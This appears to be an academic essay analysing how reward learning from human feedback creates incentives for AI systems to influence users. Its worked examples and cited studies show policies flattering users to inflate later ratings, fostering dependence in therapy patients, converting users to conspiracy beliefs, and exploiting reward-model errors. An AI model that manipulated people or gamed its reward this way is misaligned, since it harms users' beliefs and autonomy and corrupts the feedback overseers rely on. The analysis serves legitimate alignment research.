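| One cognitive state per trajectory, $f(\xi)$, which depends on the trajectory $\xi$ | $\hat R_{f(\xi)}$ | Final reward if $f(\xi)=\theta_H$; initial reward if $f(\xi)=\theta_0$ |
| One fixed $\theta$ for every trajectory | $\hat R_{\theta}$ | Privileged reward |

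Charlie's chatbot resembled the initial-reward case, but other chatbots may not. A chatbot whose users rate each reply as it arrives resembles the real-time reward case, and one whose users rate the whole conversation at the end resembles the final-reward case. In all three designs, the developer can freeze the reward model before training the policy.

The real-time case also leaves a gap in the data, because people score each step only as they are at that step. The reward model therefore never learns what natural Bob thinks about exposures that would take place after his conversion, though he may object to them strongly.

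The case with one cognitive state per trajectory needs more than the stated assumptions provide. If the system is still exposing Bob at the end, he finishes as a believer and scores his first exposure at +100. If the system stops, he finishes in his natural state and scores that exposure at −100. The first step is identical in both trajectories, so a reward model that looks at one step at a time must give it a single number, and no single number is right for both. State expressivity doesn't help, because it reveals Bob's current $\theta$ and not the one he will end up with. Letting the reward model score whole trajectories fixes the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove elsewhere in the paper that any objective defined on trajectories can become an ordinary MDP reward if the state includes the full history and the system receives the whole score on the last step.

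The proof also assumes that people report their reward as a number. Developers more often collect comparisons, which in the Bradley-Terry model determine only the difference between two scores. If Bob always compares two replies at the same point in a conversation, his answers leave an unknown constant at each point, and this constant may differ between his cognitive states. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant everywhere is harmless, because the reward model still ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does. But a constant that varies with $\theta$ changes the real-time total, so a policy can gain by moving Bob into whichever state has the larger constant. This was the case for the person whose second cognitive state gave everything 20 extra points. Comparisons made within each state could not reveal those 20 points, or show that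 a reward model had added them by mistake.

### The argument for the non-ideal case

Carroll and colleagues expect that current methods would "almost certainly" still create influence incentives if the assumptions failed. Their argument has four premises:

1. Without the assumptions, the learned reward is a mixture of the judgements of different people in different cognitive states.
2. A fixed mixture is a privileged reward, though perhaps one that belongs to no cognitive state anybody could reach.
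3. A privileged reward creates potentially undesirable influence incentives, unless it encodes the correct trade-off between the judgements it combines.
4. A mixture that nobody designed is unlikely to encode that trade-off.

They infer that their idealised correspondences are probably a favourable picture of existing methods.

The claim that the reward becomes a mixture is right when state expressivity fails. Suppose people report numerical scores and the developer fits $\hat R$ by least squares. Where the model's inputs don't reveal who is judging, the best fit is the average

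$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta \mid s,a,s')\, R_\theta(s,a,s')$$

in which each weight is the share of the feedback on that step that came from people in state $\theta$. The weights are the same everywhere only if the step carries no clue to $\theta$, and the mixture argument concerns that special case. With comparisons in place of scores, the result is not in general a weighted average at all.

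Failures of the other two assumptions need not produce a mixture. Suppose that the state still reveals $\theta$ and feedback comes from the current $\theta$, but half of all users convert after one exposure to conspiracy theories while the other half never do. The shared dynamics assumption then fails, but the reward model can still be perfectly accurate about everyone. Over ten steps, with inaction worth zero, the best policy shows everyone conspiracy theories once and keeps showing them only to those who convert. It earns 800 points from each convert and loses 100 on each of the others, an average gain of 350 per user. The first exposure tests who is susceptible. This is a nasty influence incentive, but the mixture argument does not explain it.

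The step from a fixed mixture to a privileged reward follows almost directly from the definition. If the weights $w_\theta$ are constant, $\sum_\theta w_\theta R_\theta$ is one function that scores every step, and a privileged reward need not belong to anyone. But we learn little about what the function rewards by calling it privileged, so the argument depends on the remaining two premises.

### When a fixed mixture creates an influence incentive

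Write $J_w(\pi)$ for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns under the mixture:

$$J_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_\theta w_\theta\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Let $\Pi_{\text{nat}}$ be the set of policies under which $\theta$ evolves just as it would under inaction. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the mixture creates an influence incentive exactly when every policy that maximises $J_w$ lies outside this set. Provided both maxima exist, that is the same as

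$$\max_{\pi} J_w(\pi) > \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{nat}}} J_w(\pi)$$

Having arbitrary weights is not enough to satisfy this condition.

We can use Bob's example to calculate the threshold. The full version also includes scores for inaction, 10 from natural Bob and −100 from influenced Bob. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish natural Bob from influenced Bob, and natural Bob gave a share $w$ of the feedback on each action. Inaction then scores $10w - 100(1-w)$ per step, and exposure scores $-100w + 100(1-w)$.

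| Natural Bob's share of the feedback | Inaction, per step | Exposure, per step | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | −100 | Leave him alone |
| 70% | −23 | −40 | Leave him alone |
| 60% | −34 | −20 | Expose him |
| 50% | −45 | 0 | Expose him |
| 0% | −100 | 100 | Expose him |

Exposure scores higher than inaction whenever $w$ is below $20/31$, about 65 per cent. This can happen even when natural Bob supplies a clear majority of the feedback, because he prefers inaction by 110 points while influenced Bob prefers exposure by 200. The horizon makes no difference here because the mixture gives an exposure the same score whichever Bob is present.

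At 70 per cent there is no influence incentive, even though the reward mixes two incompatible judgements. This result also counts against the idea that the idealised case is the favourable one. With a fully expressive state and feedback from the current Bob, the same scores make it optimal to convert him once the horizon reaches three steps. When the reward model can't tell the two Bobs apart, the incentive disappears. Carroll and colleagues say only that their correspondences are "likely" favourable, so one counterexample doesn't refute them, but it shows that the direction of the effect depends on the setting.

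There are other exceptions. If nothing the system does can alter $\theta$, no objective creates an influence incentive, whatever its weights. Carroll and colleagues' list of optimal policies also includes privileged rewards under which doing nothing is optimal, such as those of natural Bob, tired Diana and Derek the unhappy poet. It is hard to maintain that all three encode the correct trade-off. Tired Diana's reward function creates no influence incentive, but anyone who believes that her trainer ought to get her off the couch will think it gets the trade-off wrong by leading to too little influence rather than too much.

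The premise is more convincing as a claim about systems that deal with many people in many situations. To avoid any incentive to influence people, a fixed reward function for a general chatbot would have to favour leaving their minds unchanged in every kind of conversation, and hardly any useful function does. "Almost certainly" is fair on that reading, though largely because the definition of influence is so broad. Whether the influence would be *undesirable* depends on the trade-off.

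### What would count as the right trade-off

Saying that an arbitrary mixture is unlikely to be right assumes a standard for what is right. Such a standard is hard to set for Bob and Diana, because their stories share the same mathematics. Someone who wants Bob left alone and Diana nudged needs a weight on the original state of mind that is above $20/31$ in Bob's case and below it in Diana's. No rule that uses only states, actions and scores can produce both results. Choosing the weights therefore requires a view about which changes are good for people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different model of preference change, in which the aim of alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

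This supports the premise up to a point. If the right weights depend on values that the data do not contain, fitting a reward model to whatever feedback arrives will get them right only by luck. But the weights don't always have to be exact. In Bob's case, anything above 65 per cent protects him. The weights also aren't arbitrary in the sense of random, because they reflect who gave the feedback. If most annotators have never met the system, their unaltered judgements will dominate, which would tend to protect Bob and leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues also mention a finding that, under certain assumptions, RLHF combines different users' preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is more structured than "arbitrary" suggests.

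The argument shows that undesirable influence incentives can persist when the idealised assumptions fail, and gives some reason to expect them in systems with a wide range of users and tasks. It doesn't show that they arise in every setting, or how strong they are.

### When training does not cover deployment

If coverage fails, the reward model has to score situations on which it had little or no feedback, and those scores need not be an average of anyone's judgements. Optimisation then favours behaviour that the model scores too highly, as happened with the frozen Atari reward model.

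*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a system can produce three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. They score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on an irrelevant feature. A flawed reward model puts 60 per cent of its weight on acceptability and 40 per cent on the irrelevant feature, which gives totals of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output scores highest. This output is rare before optimisation, so a developer who checks the reward model on typical outputs will find that it ranks them correctly. Training then multiplies the probability of each output by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. If the best output starts out 50 times as common as the worst, the worst becomes more common than the best once $\lambda$ falls below about 0.005.

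This is usually called reward over-optimisation, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy really has become better at getting high scores from the reward model, but those scores no longer reflect what users want.

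Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far optimisation can go before this limits it. They needed a true reward to measure against, so they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge. This "gold" model compared pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 replies each. For various values of $N$ up to 8,192, they picked the reply that the small model scored highest among $N$ candidates and looked up its gold score.

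Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible replies, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of possible replies relevant to a given prompt. $K$ measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. Picking the best of 8,192 replies gives a $K$ of about 8. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which replies are better.

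The measurements fitted this well. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation ($R^2$) in the highest gold score at any $N$, while a line in $M$ explained only 57.1 per cent. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent. The exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth, since $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when added noise changed a third of the labels.

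The gold model that judges replies in this experiment has no moods or beliefs that a reply could change, and every prompt is the opening turn of a conversation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also takes its labels from a fixed model, which has 7 billion parameters. Such experiments can measure how far a learned reward departs from a fixed standard, but they have no $\theta$ for a policy to influence. Aouad and colleagues name tests with human preferences as future work.

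### Exploiting an error and influencing a person

A policy exploits an error when $\hat R$ scores its behaviour higher than the person whose judgement $\hat R$ is meant to represent would. Exploiting an error and influencing someone can each happen without the other. A garbled reply might get a high score and leave the user's outlook unchanged. Derek's assistant turns him into an unhappy poet without exploiting any error, since the reward model correctly represents what he wanted at the start.

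Some behaviour both earns mistakenly high scores from a reward model and influences the user. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists sycophantic agreement, padding and fabricated reasoning among the habits that make a reward model's scores diverge from true quality. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief about her medication, and the reply scores highly. The score is an error if the reward model was supposed to represent a well-informed judge. If the user leaves the conversation more confident in the belief, the reply has also influenced her. Clickbait can also do both. Carroll and colleagues give it as an example of what reward learning can mistake for people's preferences, and in their example it also leaves a news reader disillusioned.

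An error in the reward model can even create the incentive to influence people. Suppose the reward model for the clinic's therapy chatbot is meant to represent the director's judgement, but the feedback covers only patients in their first weeks of treatment. After a year, some patients have become dependent on the chatbot and thank it effusively. The director would score a session with a dependent patient at 0 and one with an independent patient at 5. The reward model, which has no data on dependent patients, treats the thanks as a sign of satisfaction and gives 8. The policy now gains 3 points per session by making patients dependent. This is a direct incentive, because the patient's state of mind affects what she types, which in turn earns the points. The policy also caused the failure of coverage itself, by changing patients in ways that the feedback doesn't cover.

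Feedback on long-term patients would fix this problem, since a reward model that scored dependence at 0 would give the policy no incentive to encourage it. That feedback would not help Derek, whose assistant goes wrong even though its reward model is already accurate.

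## Mental states the system cannot observe

When the reward model could not distinguish natural Bob from influenced Bob, it gave an exposure the same score whichever of them was present, so influencing him brought no extra reward later. That result depended on a fixed mixture of their judgements. In practice, a reward model usually has some information about the mental state of the person judging. It cannot observe that state directly, but its input can include the conversation so far, and some conversations leave people more trusting or better disposed than others.

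### Weights that change with the situation

A reward model fitted to numerical scores averages the judgements of people it cannot distinguish, with weights $\mathbb{P}(\theta \mid s,a)$ that depend on who gave feedback on action $a$ in situation $s$. These weights can still vary between situations after the model is frozen, so a policy can collect higher scores for the same behaviour by moving the conversation into a situation with more generous judges. Carroll and colleagues mention in a footnote that influence incentives can persist when $\theta$ is only partly observable, and a small example with invented numbers shows how.

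At each step, an assistant gives either a plain answer or a flattering one. Some users are critical and others are trusting. Both kinds rate the plain answer two points higher than the flattering one, but trusting users rate every answer five points higher than critical users do.

| Who is scoring | Plain answer | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| A critical user | 4 | 2 |
| A trusting user | 9 | 7 |
| Average before any flattery (20% trusting) | 5 | 3 |
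| Average after flattery (80% trusting) | 8 | 6 |

One flattering reply raises the share of trusting users from 20 to 80 per cent, where it stays. Plain answers do not change users' trust. Users score each reply according to whether they were trusting when it arrived. The reward model cannot observe which users are trusting, but its input includes whether the assistant has flattered the user before, so it learns the averages in the last two rows.

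Plain answers throughout earn $5H$ over $H$ steps. Flattering once at the start earns 3 for the flattery and 8 for each plain answer after it:

$$3 + 8(H-1) = 8H - 5$$

Flattery scores 3 over a single step, against 5 for never flattering, but it wins by 11 to 10 over two steps and by 75 to 50 over ten. In the longer runs, the best policy flatters the user only in its first reply, because once the record shows flattery, a plain answer scores more than another compliment. Anyone who read the transcripts would find one ingratiating reply followed by a long run of good answers.

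In general, let $c$ be what flattery costs in the step where it happens, $g$ the extra points that a trusting user gives to any reply, and $\Delta w$ the rise in the share of trusting users. Flattery pays when

$$(H-1)\, g\, \Delta w > c$$

Even a small effect on users can make flattery worthwhile. Over ten steps, flattery that raised the share of trusting users from 20 to 25 per cent would still increase the total reward, though by only a quarter of a point.

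Nothing in this example is an error in the reward model. Each score is the correct average for the people who are in that situation. Nor is it the fixed mixture in Carroll and colleagues' argument about the non-ideal case. If $s$ contains the whole history of the interaction, the policy acts only on that history, and new users resemble those who gave the feedback, then the mix of cognitive states after a given history is the same whichever policy produced it. It follows that

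$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \hat R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the real-time objective, so feedback from people in their current state leads to real-time reward even when $\theta$ is hidden. The incentives of that objective therefore remain. Hiding $\theta$ only prevents the policy from treating two people with the same history differently.

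The five points might reflect real enjoyment or only a more lenient use of the scale, and the ratings look the same in both cases. If most users are in fact much happier with the same plain answers, the assistant arguably did them a favour. If trusting users are also slower to notice a wrong answer, the change may harm them while their scores go up.

The incentive in this example is an influence incentive but not a direct one. The points depend on the record of past flattery, so setting a user's trust with the imaginary dial would not change the policy's reward. The policy would flatter even a user who was immune to flattery. A real reward model probably has better evidence of the user's state, such as the warmth of the user's messages. If it learns that people who write warmly give high scores, the policy can earn the extra points only by making the user warmer, and the incentive becomes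 direct.

### What the model sees and when people rate

The gain from flattery disappears if the reward model's only input is the reply it is scoring. Let $w$ be the share of trusting users among the people who rated each kind of reply. A plain answer scores $4 + 5w$ and a flattering one $2 + 5w$, so the plain answer scores two points higher at every step, and past flattery cannot raise any later score.

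Under this remedy, the reward model ignores the conversation, so its scores cannot reflect whether a reply fits it. The remedy also relies on the same mix of people rating both kinds of reply. If 80 per cent of those who rated flattery were trusting, but only 20 per cent of those who rated plain answers, flattery would score 6 and a plain answer 5. Flattery would then earn more reward even over a single step, although every user prefers the plain answer. This happens whenever the share of trusting raters is more than 40 percentage points higher for flattery than for plain answers. Showing replies to raters at random prevents such a gap from arising beforehand, but it doesn't help if the flattery itself makes raters trusting before they enter a score.

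The example applies most directly to systems that learn from ratings, such as stars or a thumbs-up, because comparisons between replies at the same point in a conversation do not record how generously each group rates.

The problem gets worse if users rate a whole conversation at the end, according to the state it has left them in. Suppose a conversation has two turns, and a user's rating is the sum of the scores she gives each reply at the end. After one flattering reply and one plain one, a critical user gives $2 + 4 = 6$ and a trusting user gives $7 + 9 = 16$. If 80 per cent of users are then trusting, the average is 14. After two plain replies, a critical user gives 8 and a trusting user gives 18. If 20 per cent are then trusting, the average is 10.

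Flattery now leads by four points instead of one, because users who have been swayed by it also rate the flattery itself more favourably in retrospect. Its timing no longer matters either. When each step is scored separately, a compliment in the last reply has no benefit, but with a single rating at the end it works as well as one in the first reply. Even a one-turn conversation scores 6 with flattery and 5 without. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that the final-reward objective makes it optimal to convert Bob even when the horizon is a single step.

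### Penalising shifts in hidden preferences

A developer could try to estimate the hidden states and penalise policies that change them, instead of restricting what the reward model sees. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. At each step, a recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The recommender's only input is the history of slates and picks.

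The simulation represents preferences as directions on a circle, and a user values an item more the closer it lies to her own direction. Users start near 130 degrees and drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy, an assumption adapted from a theory in economics. The researchers also made users choose less randomly around 80 and 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement from people there. Without access to anyone's preferences, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement drove users away from where they started and gathered them in one region. A myopic recommender, which optimises only for the next pick, also lacked this access and had a weaker form of the same effect.

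To estimate those preferences, Carroll and colleagues assumed a rule for how people choose. A user with preferences $u$ picks item $x$ from slate $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$\mathbb{P}(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

where $\mathbb{P}(s=x)$ is how common the item is in the slate and a larger $\beta$ means less random choices. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. It reads a user's past slates and picks and produces a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice rule turns that distribution into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the picks that users actually made. To forecast what a new recommender would do to someone, the researchers draw a slate from it, simulate her pick, add both to her history and repeat.

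On 2,500 histories held back from training, the network estimated preferences about as well as an exact calculation with full knowledge of how users change. It still performed reasonably well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice rule, and a worse rule was detectable because it made predictions of users' choices less accurate.

The penalty takes the form of two extra judges. The recommender maximises

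$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{nat}})\Big]$$

in which every term scores the item that the user picked at step $t$. The first uses her preferences at the time, the second her initial preferences, and the third her natural preferences, approximated here by those she would have had by then if the recommender had shown items at random. In the experiments all three had equal weight. The results below come from training and evaluation with exact knowledge of the users.

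| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

With the penalty, users stayed much closer to where they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice a fall of about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28.

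A real developer would have to rely on the learned user model both to train the recommender and to evaluate it. When the learned model was used for both, the penalised recommender had an estimated sum of 15.15, close to its true sum of 15.52. The unpenalised recommender had an estimated sum of 7.17, but its true sum was 3.36. Judged by natural preferences, its estimated score was 1.48 and its true score was −1.83. The learned model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalised one, which a developer would most need to catch.

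This method would not detect some kinds of influence, because it infers preferences from choices, and choices depend only on how the options compare. A user who comes to judge every item more generously still picks the same items with the same probabilities. The flattered users in the earlier example have changed in this way. The method would still predict their choices correctly, so the usual check on the choice rule would not reveal the problem.

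Even perfect knowledge of the users' states would not be enough. If the assistant in the flattery example had the same two extra judges, with equal weights, flattery would lose two points with each of the three judges, six in all. But every plain answer after it would still get three extra points from the current users, while the other two judges would score it as they would have anyway. The total is $18H - 9$ with flattery and $15H$ without, so flattery scores higher from the fourth step instead of the second. The penalty works much better for Bob, because his initial and natural selves object to every further exposure. It is weak when one brief push is followed by behaviour that everyone likes, because the extra judges object only to the push.

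The method can also penalise harmless changes, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, because its initial and natural preferences are meant only as a short list of changes that are probably safe. For example, it would penalise tired Diana's trainer for getting her off the couch. The researchers also point out that they designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would benefit from shifting people's preferences, which may not be true of every real system. The experiment shows that the incentive can operate without access to preferences and that a penalty can weaken it, but it doesn't estimate how strong either effect would be with real users.

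### How influenced people rate a system

Experiments can test whether real people judge more generously after a system has influenced them. The best recent ones concern sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them excessively. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

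In one of the three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone they knew and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot. The chatbot had two versions, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same work). In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong.

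The sycophantic chatbot changed what people thought about their own conflicts. After the live conversations, its users placed themselves about one point further towards being in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also gave the chatbot better marks:

| Measure | Difference after sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| Quality of the response, live conversation | +0.46 points (9%) |
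| Quality of the response, imagined disputes | +0.64 and +0.90 points |
| Trust in its competence, live conversation | +0.43 points (8%) |
| Trust in its morals, live conversation | +0.45 points (9%) |
| Likelihood of using it again, live conversation | +0.61 points (13%) |

People give these ratings after the conversation has changed their mental state, as in the two-turn example. A developer who trained a reward model on them would reward the sycophantic chatbot and the change it produced in its users.

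We cannot tell from the experiments how much of the higher rating comes from that change. Participants rated the same replies that had influenced them, so they may simply have enjoyed being told that they were right. If so, the assumption in the invented example that users prefer the plain answer was wrong. Flattery would raise ratings immediately, and the influence would be a by-product. The experiments also compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones and included no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Part of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect people's dislike of condemnation, which a plain answer need not contain.

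One of the experiments shows that people in different states of mind can give identical words different scores. The researchers told some participants that a reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system, although an AI system had written all the replies. Participants who believed a person wrote the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and its moral trustworthiness 1.09 points higher. In DR-MDP terms, this belief is part of $\theta$, and it changed the score while the action stayed the same. Because the researchers supplied the belief, the result doesn't show that a chatbot can produce a similar shift by flattering people.

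A direct test would randomly assign people to a flattering or a plain first conversation, then ask them all to rate the same plain answer. The difference between the groups' ratings would correspond to the three-point rise in a plain answer's score in the flattery example. Cheng and colleagues did not run this test. Their results on trust and willingness to return suggest that some effect might carry over to later replies, but participants only stated their intentions, a few minutes after a single session.

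Evidence from ordinary use covers far more people, but with much less control. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A Claude model classified each conversation by its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the chatbot's, or take over decisions that ought to express her values. The model also checked for signs that any of these had happened, such as a user thanking the chatbot for opening her eyes to a conspiracy or regretting having sent a message it wrote for her.

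Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues' explanation is that distorted judgements and actions are often identified from users' regret, whereas people who adopt a false belief usually go on believing it. A reward model fitted to these ratings would tend to discourage influence that users notice and regret, and encourage influence they don't notice.

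The thumbs ratings are weaker evidence of causation than the experiments. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different one. Users who were trusting from the start may be both easier to mislead and quicker to give a thumbs-up. The classification also overlaps with the ratings it is supposed to explain, since a user who writes that the chatbot has opened her eyes has already said she is pleased. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the system. If so, it would be premature to call the pattern a distortion of what users want.

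In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the researchers found signs of an adopted false belief in only 0.048 per cent, or about one in 2,000. This rarity gives limited protection, because a reward model that can recognise such a conversation will score it mainly on feedback from similar ones. Ordinary conversations therefore do not dilute the effect, although the model has less data on the rare cases.

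Sharma and colleagues also warn that people who regret following the chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. Missing ratings can shift the weights even if nobody changes her mind. If there are 80 critical users and 20 trusting ones, and flattery persuades none of them but drives away 75 of the critical users, then 80 per cent of the 25 who remain are trusting. The reward model therefore learns the same score of 8 for a plain answer after flattery. If the developer then trains the policy on simulated users who never leave, flattery earns more reward, as before. If a departure ends the conversation and its rewards, flattery earns less, because the policy gets no later points from the users it has driven away.

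Developers rarely train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the chatbot to take over her judgement, kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, and generated 32 replies to each. Picking the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, though the automated grader was noisy and the prompts were not typical of real use.

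However, the test compares replies at a single point in a conversation. The reward model in the flattery example would do even better on this test, since it scores the plain answer higher both before and after flattery. The incentive to flatter appears only when a policy learns to maximise total reward over several turns.

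## One reward learned from several people

The critical and trusting users in the flattery example agreed that the plain answer was better. But people who give feedback on a real chatbot often disagree about which reply is better, even when nothing has changed their minds. A developer who fits one reward model to all of their feedback settles these disagreements by some rule, usually without having chosen it. The rule is a plain average for numerical scores, as in the earlier examples, but a different one for comparisons between pairs of replies.

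### What comparisons add up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out the rule for comparisons. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as who she is, what mood she is in or which instructions she is following. Take a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of alternatives, for instance the possible replies to one prompt, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$, with ties counting as half. The Borda count of $a$ is

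$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

or the average chance that $a$ wins against an alternative picked at random. It takes its name from an old voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model $\hat u$ fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks alternatives in exactly this order:

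$$\hat u(a) > \hat u(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b)$$

The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Leaving aside a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, the best-fitting scores satisfy

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

for every alternative $a$, where $\sigma$ converts a gap between two scores into a probability of winning. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it meets each rival once, and the right side is the number it gets from people. An alternative that wins more often needs a higher score to make the two sides match.

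The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any alternative any score. It concerns only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a small example in which this order differs from the order of the averages. Three groups of people score three alternatives as follows.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
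| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average score | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Alternative $a$ has by far the highest average, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each of the others. The reward model still ranks $b$ first, because $b$ beats $c$ by 90 to 10, while $a$ beats $c$ by only 60 to 40. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares gives $b$ about 1.17, $a$ about 1.03 and $c$ zero, so the model predicts that 54 per cent of people will prefer $b$ to $a$, when only 40 per cent do. If the developer had not shown anyone $c$, the reward model would have ranked $a$ first.

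The other replies in the pool can therefore affect which of two replies scores higher. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a caution from Dai and Fleisig that a chatbot's possible outputs form a vast continuous space, and that the chatbot changes while developers collect the data. The replies that people compare usually come from some version of the chatbot, so the pool is not a uniform sample of possible replies, and the theorem describes real training only approximately.

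Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda counts and averages rank alternatives in the same order if people's departures from the average are independent across alternatives and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. This assumption is reasonable for random inattention, but it fails when one reply divides people and another does not, as with $a$ and $b$ above.

No algorithm can always recover people's average score for an alternative from comparisons alone. Suppose that everyone scores $a$ at 0, while half of people score $b$ at 3 and the other half score it at −1. The average for $b$ is 1. If the scores for $b$ were instead 1 and −3, its average would be −1. In both cases half of people prefer $b$ and half prefer $a$, so the comparison data are identical, even though $b$ has the higher average in the first case and $a$ has the higher average in the second.

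The missing information is how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. Averaging everyone's preferences would have given those few more weight. But as the researchers acknowledge, averaging favours whoever has the most extreme preferences. It also counts a point from one person the same as a point from another, as the real-time objective did with the two Bobs.

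### When an average pays for converting a minority

Neither rule considers what a policy might do to the people who lose out. A simple illustration with averages shows why that matters. A service can show its users two kinds of content, A and B. Group A, 60 per cent of users, scores content A at 10 and content B at −5. Group B, the other 40 per cent, scores them the other way round. A reward model that does not know which group a user belongs to learns the averages:

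$$\hat R(A) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-5) = 4, \qquad \hat R(B) = 0.6 \times (-5) + 0.4 \times 10 = 1$$

A group-B user leaves after seeing content A once, unless the system has first persuaded her that A is worth her time. Persuading her takes one step and scores 0. Suppose the policy can recognise her group, perhaps from her account history, though the reward model cannot. Over three steps, the policy could treat her in the following ways.

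| What the policy does | Averaged reward | By group B's scores | By group A's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade, A, A | 8 | −10 | 20 |
| B, B, A | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| A, after which she leaves | 4 | −5 | 10 |
| B, B, B | 3 | 30 | −15 |

Persuading her gives the highest averaged reward if there are at least three steps. Over two steps, persuasion yields 4 points and the best alternative yields 5, because persuading her leaves only one step to show content A. Each step after that adds 4 points to the persuasion policy's total and only 1 to the best alternative's.

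The averaged reward is 8 whether persuasion gives her group A's tastes or only makes her willing to put up with content A. In the first case, she may end up enjoying herself. In the second, she has lost three steps of what she likes and sat through two of what she dislikes.

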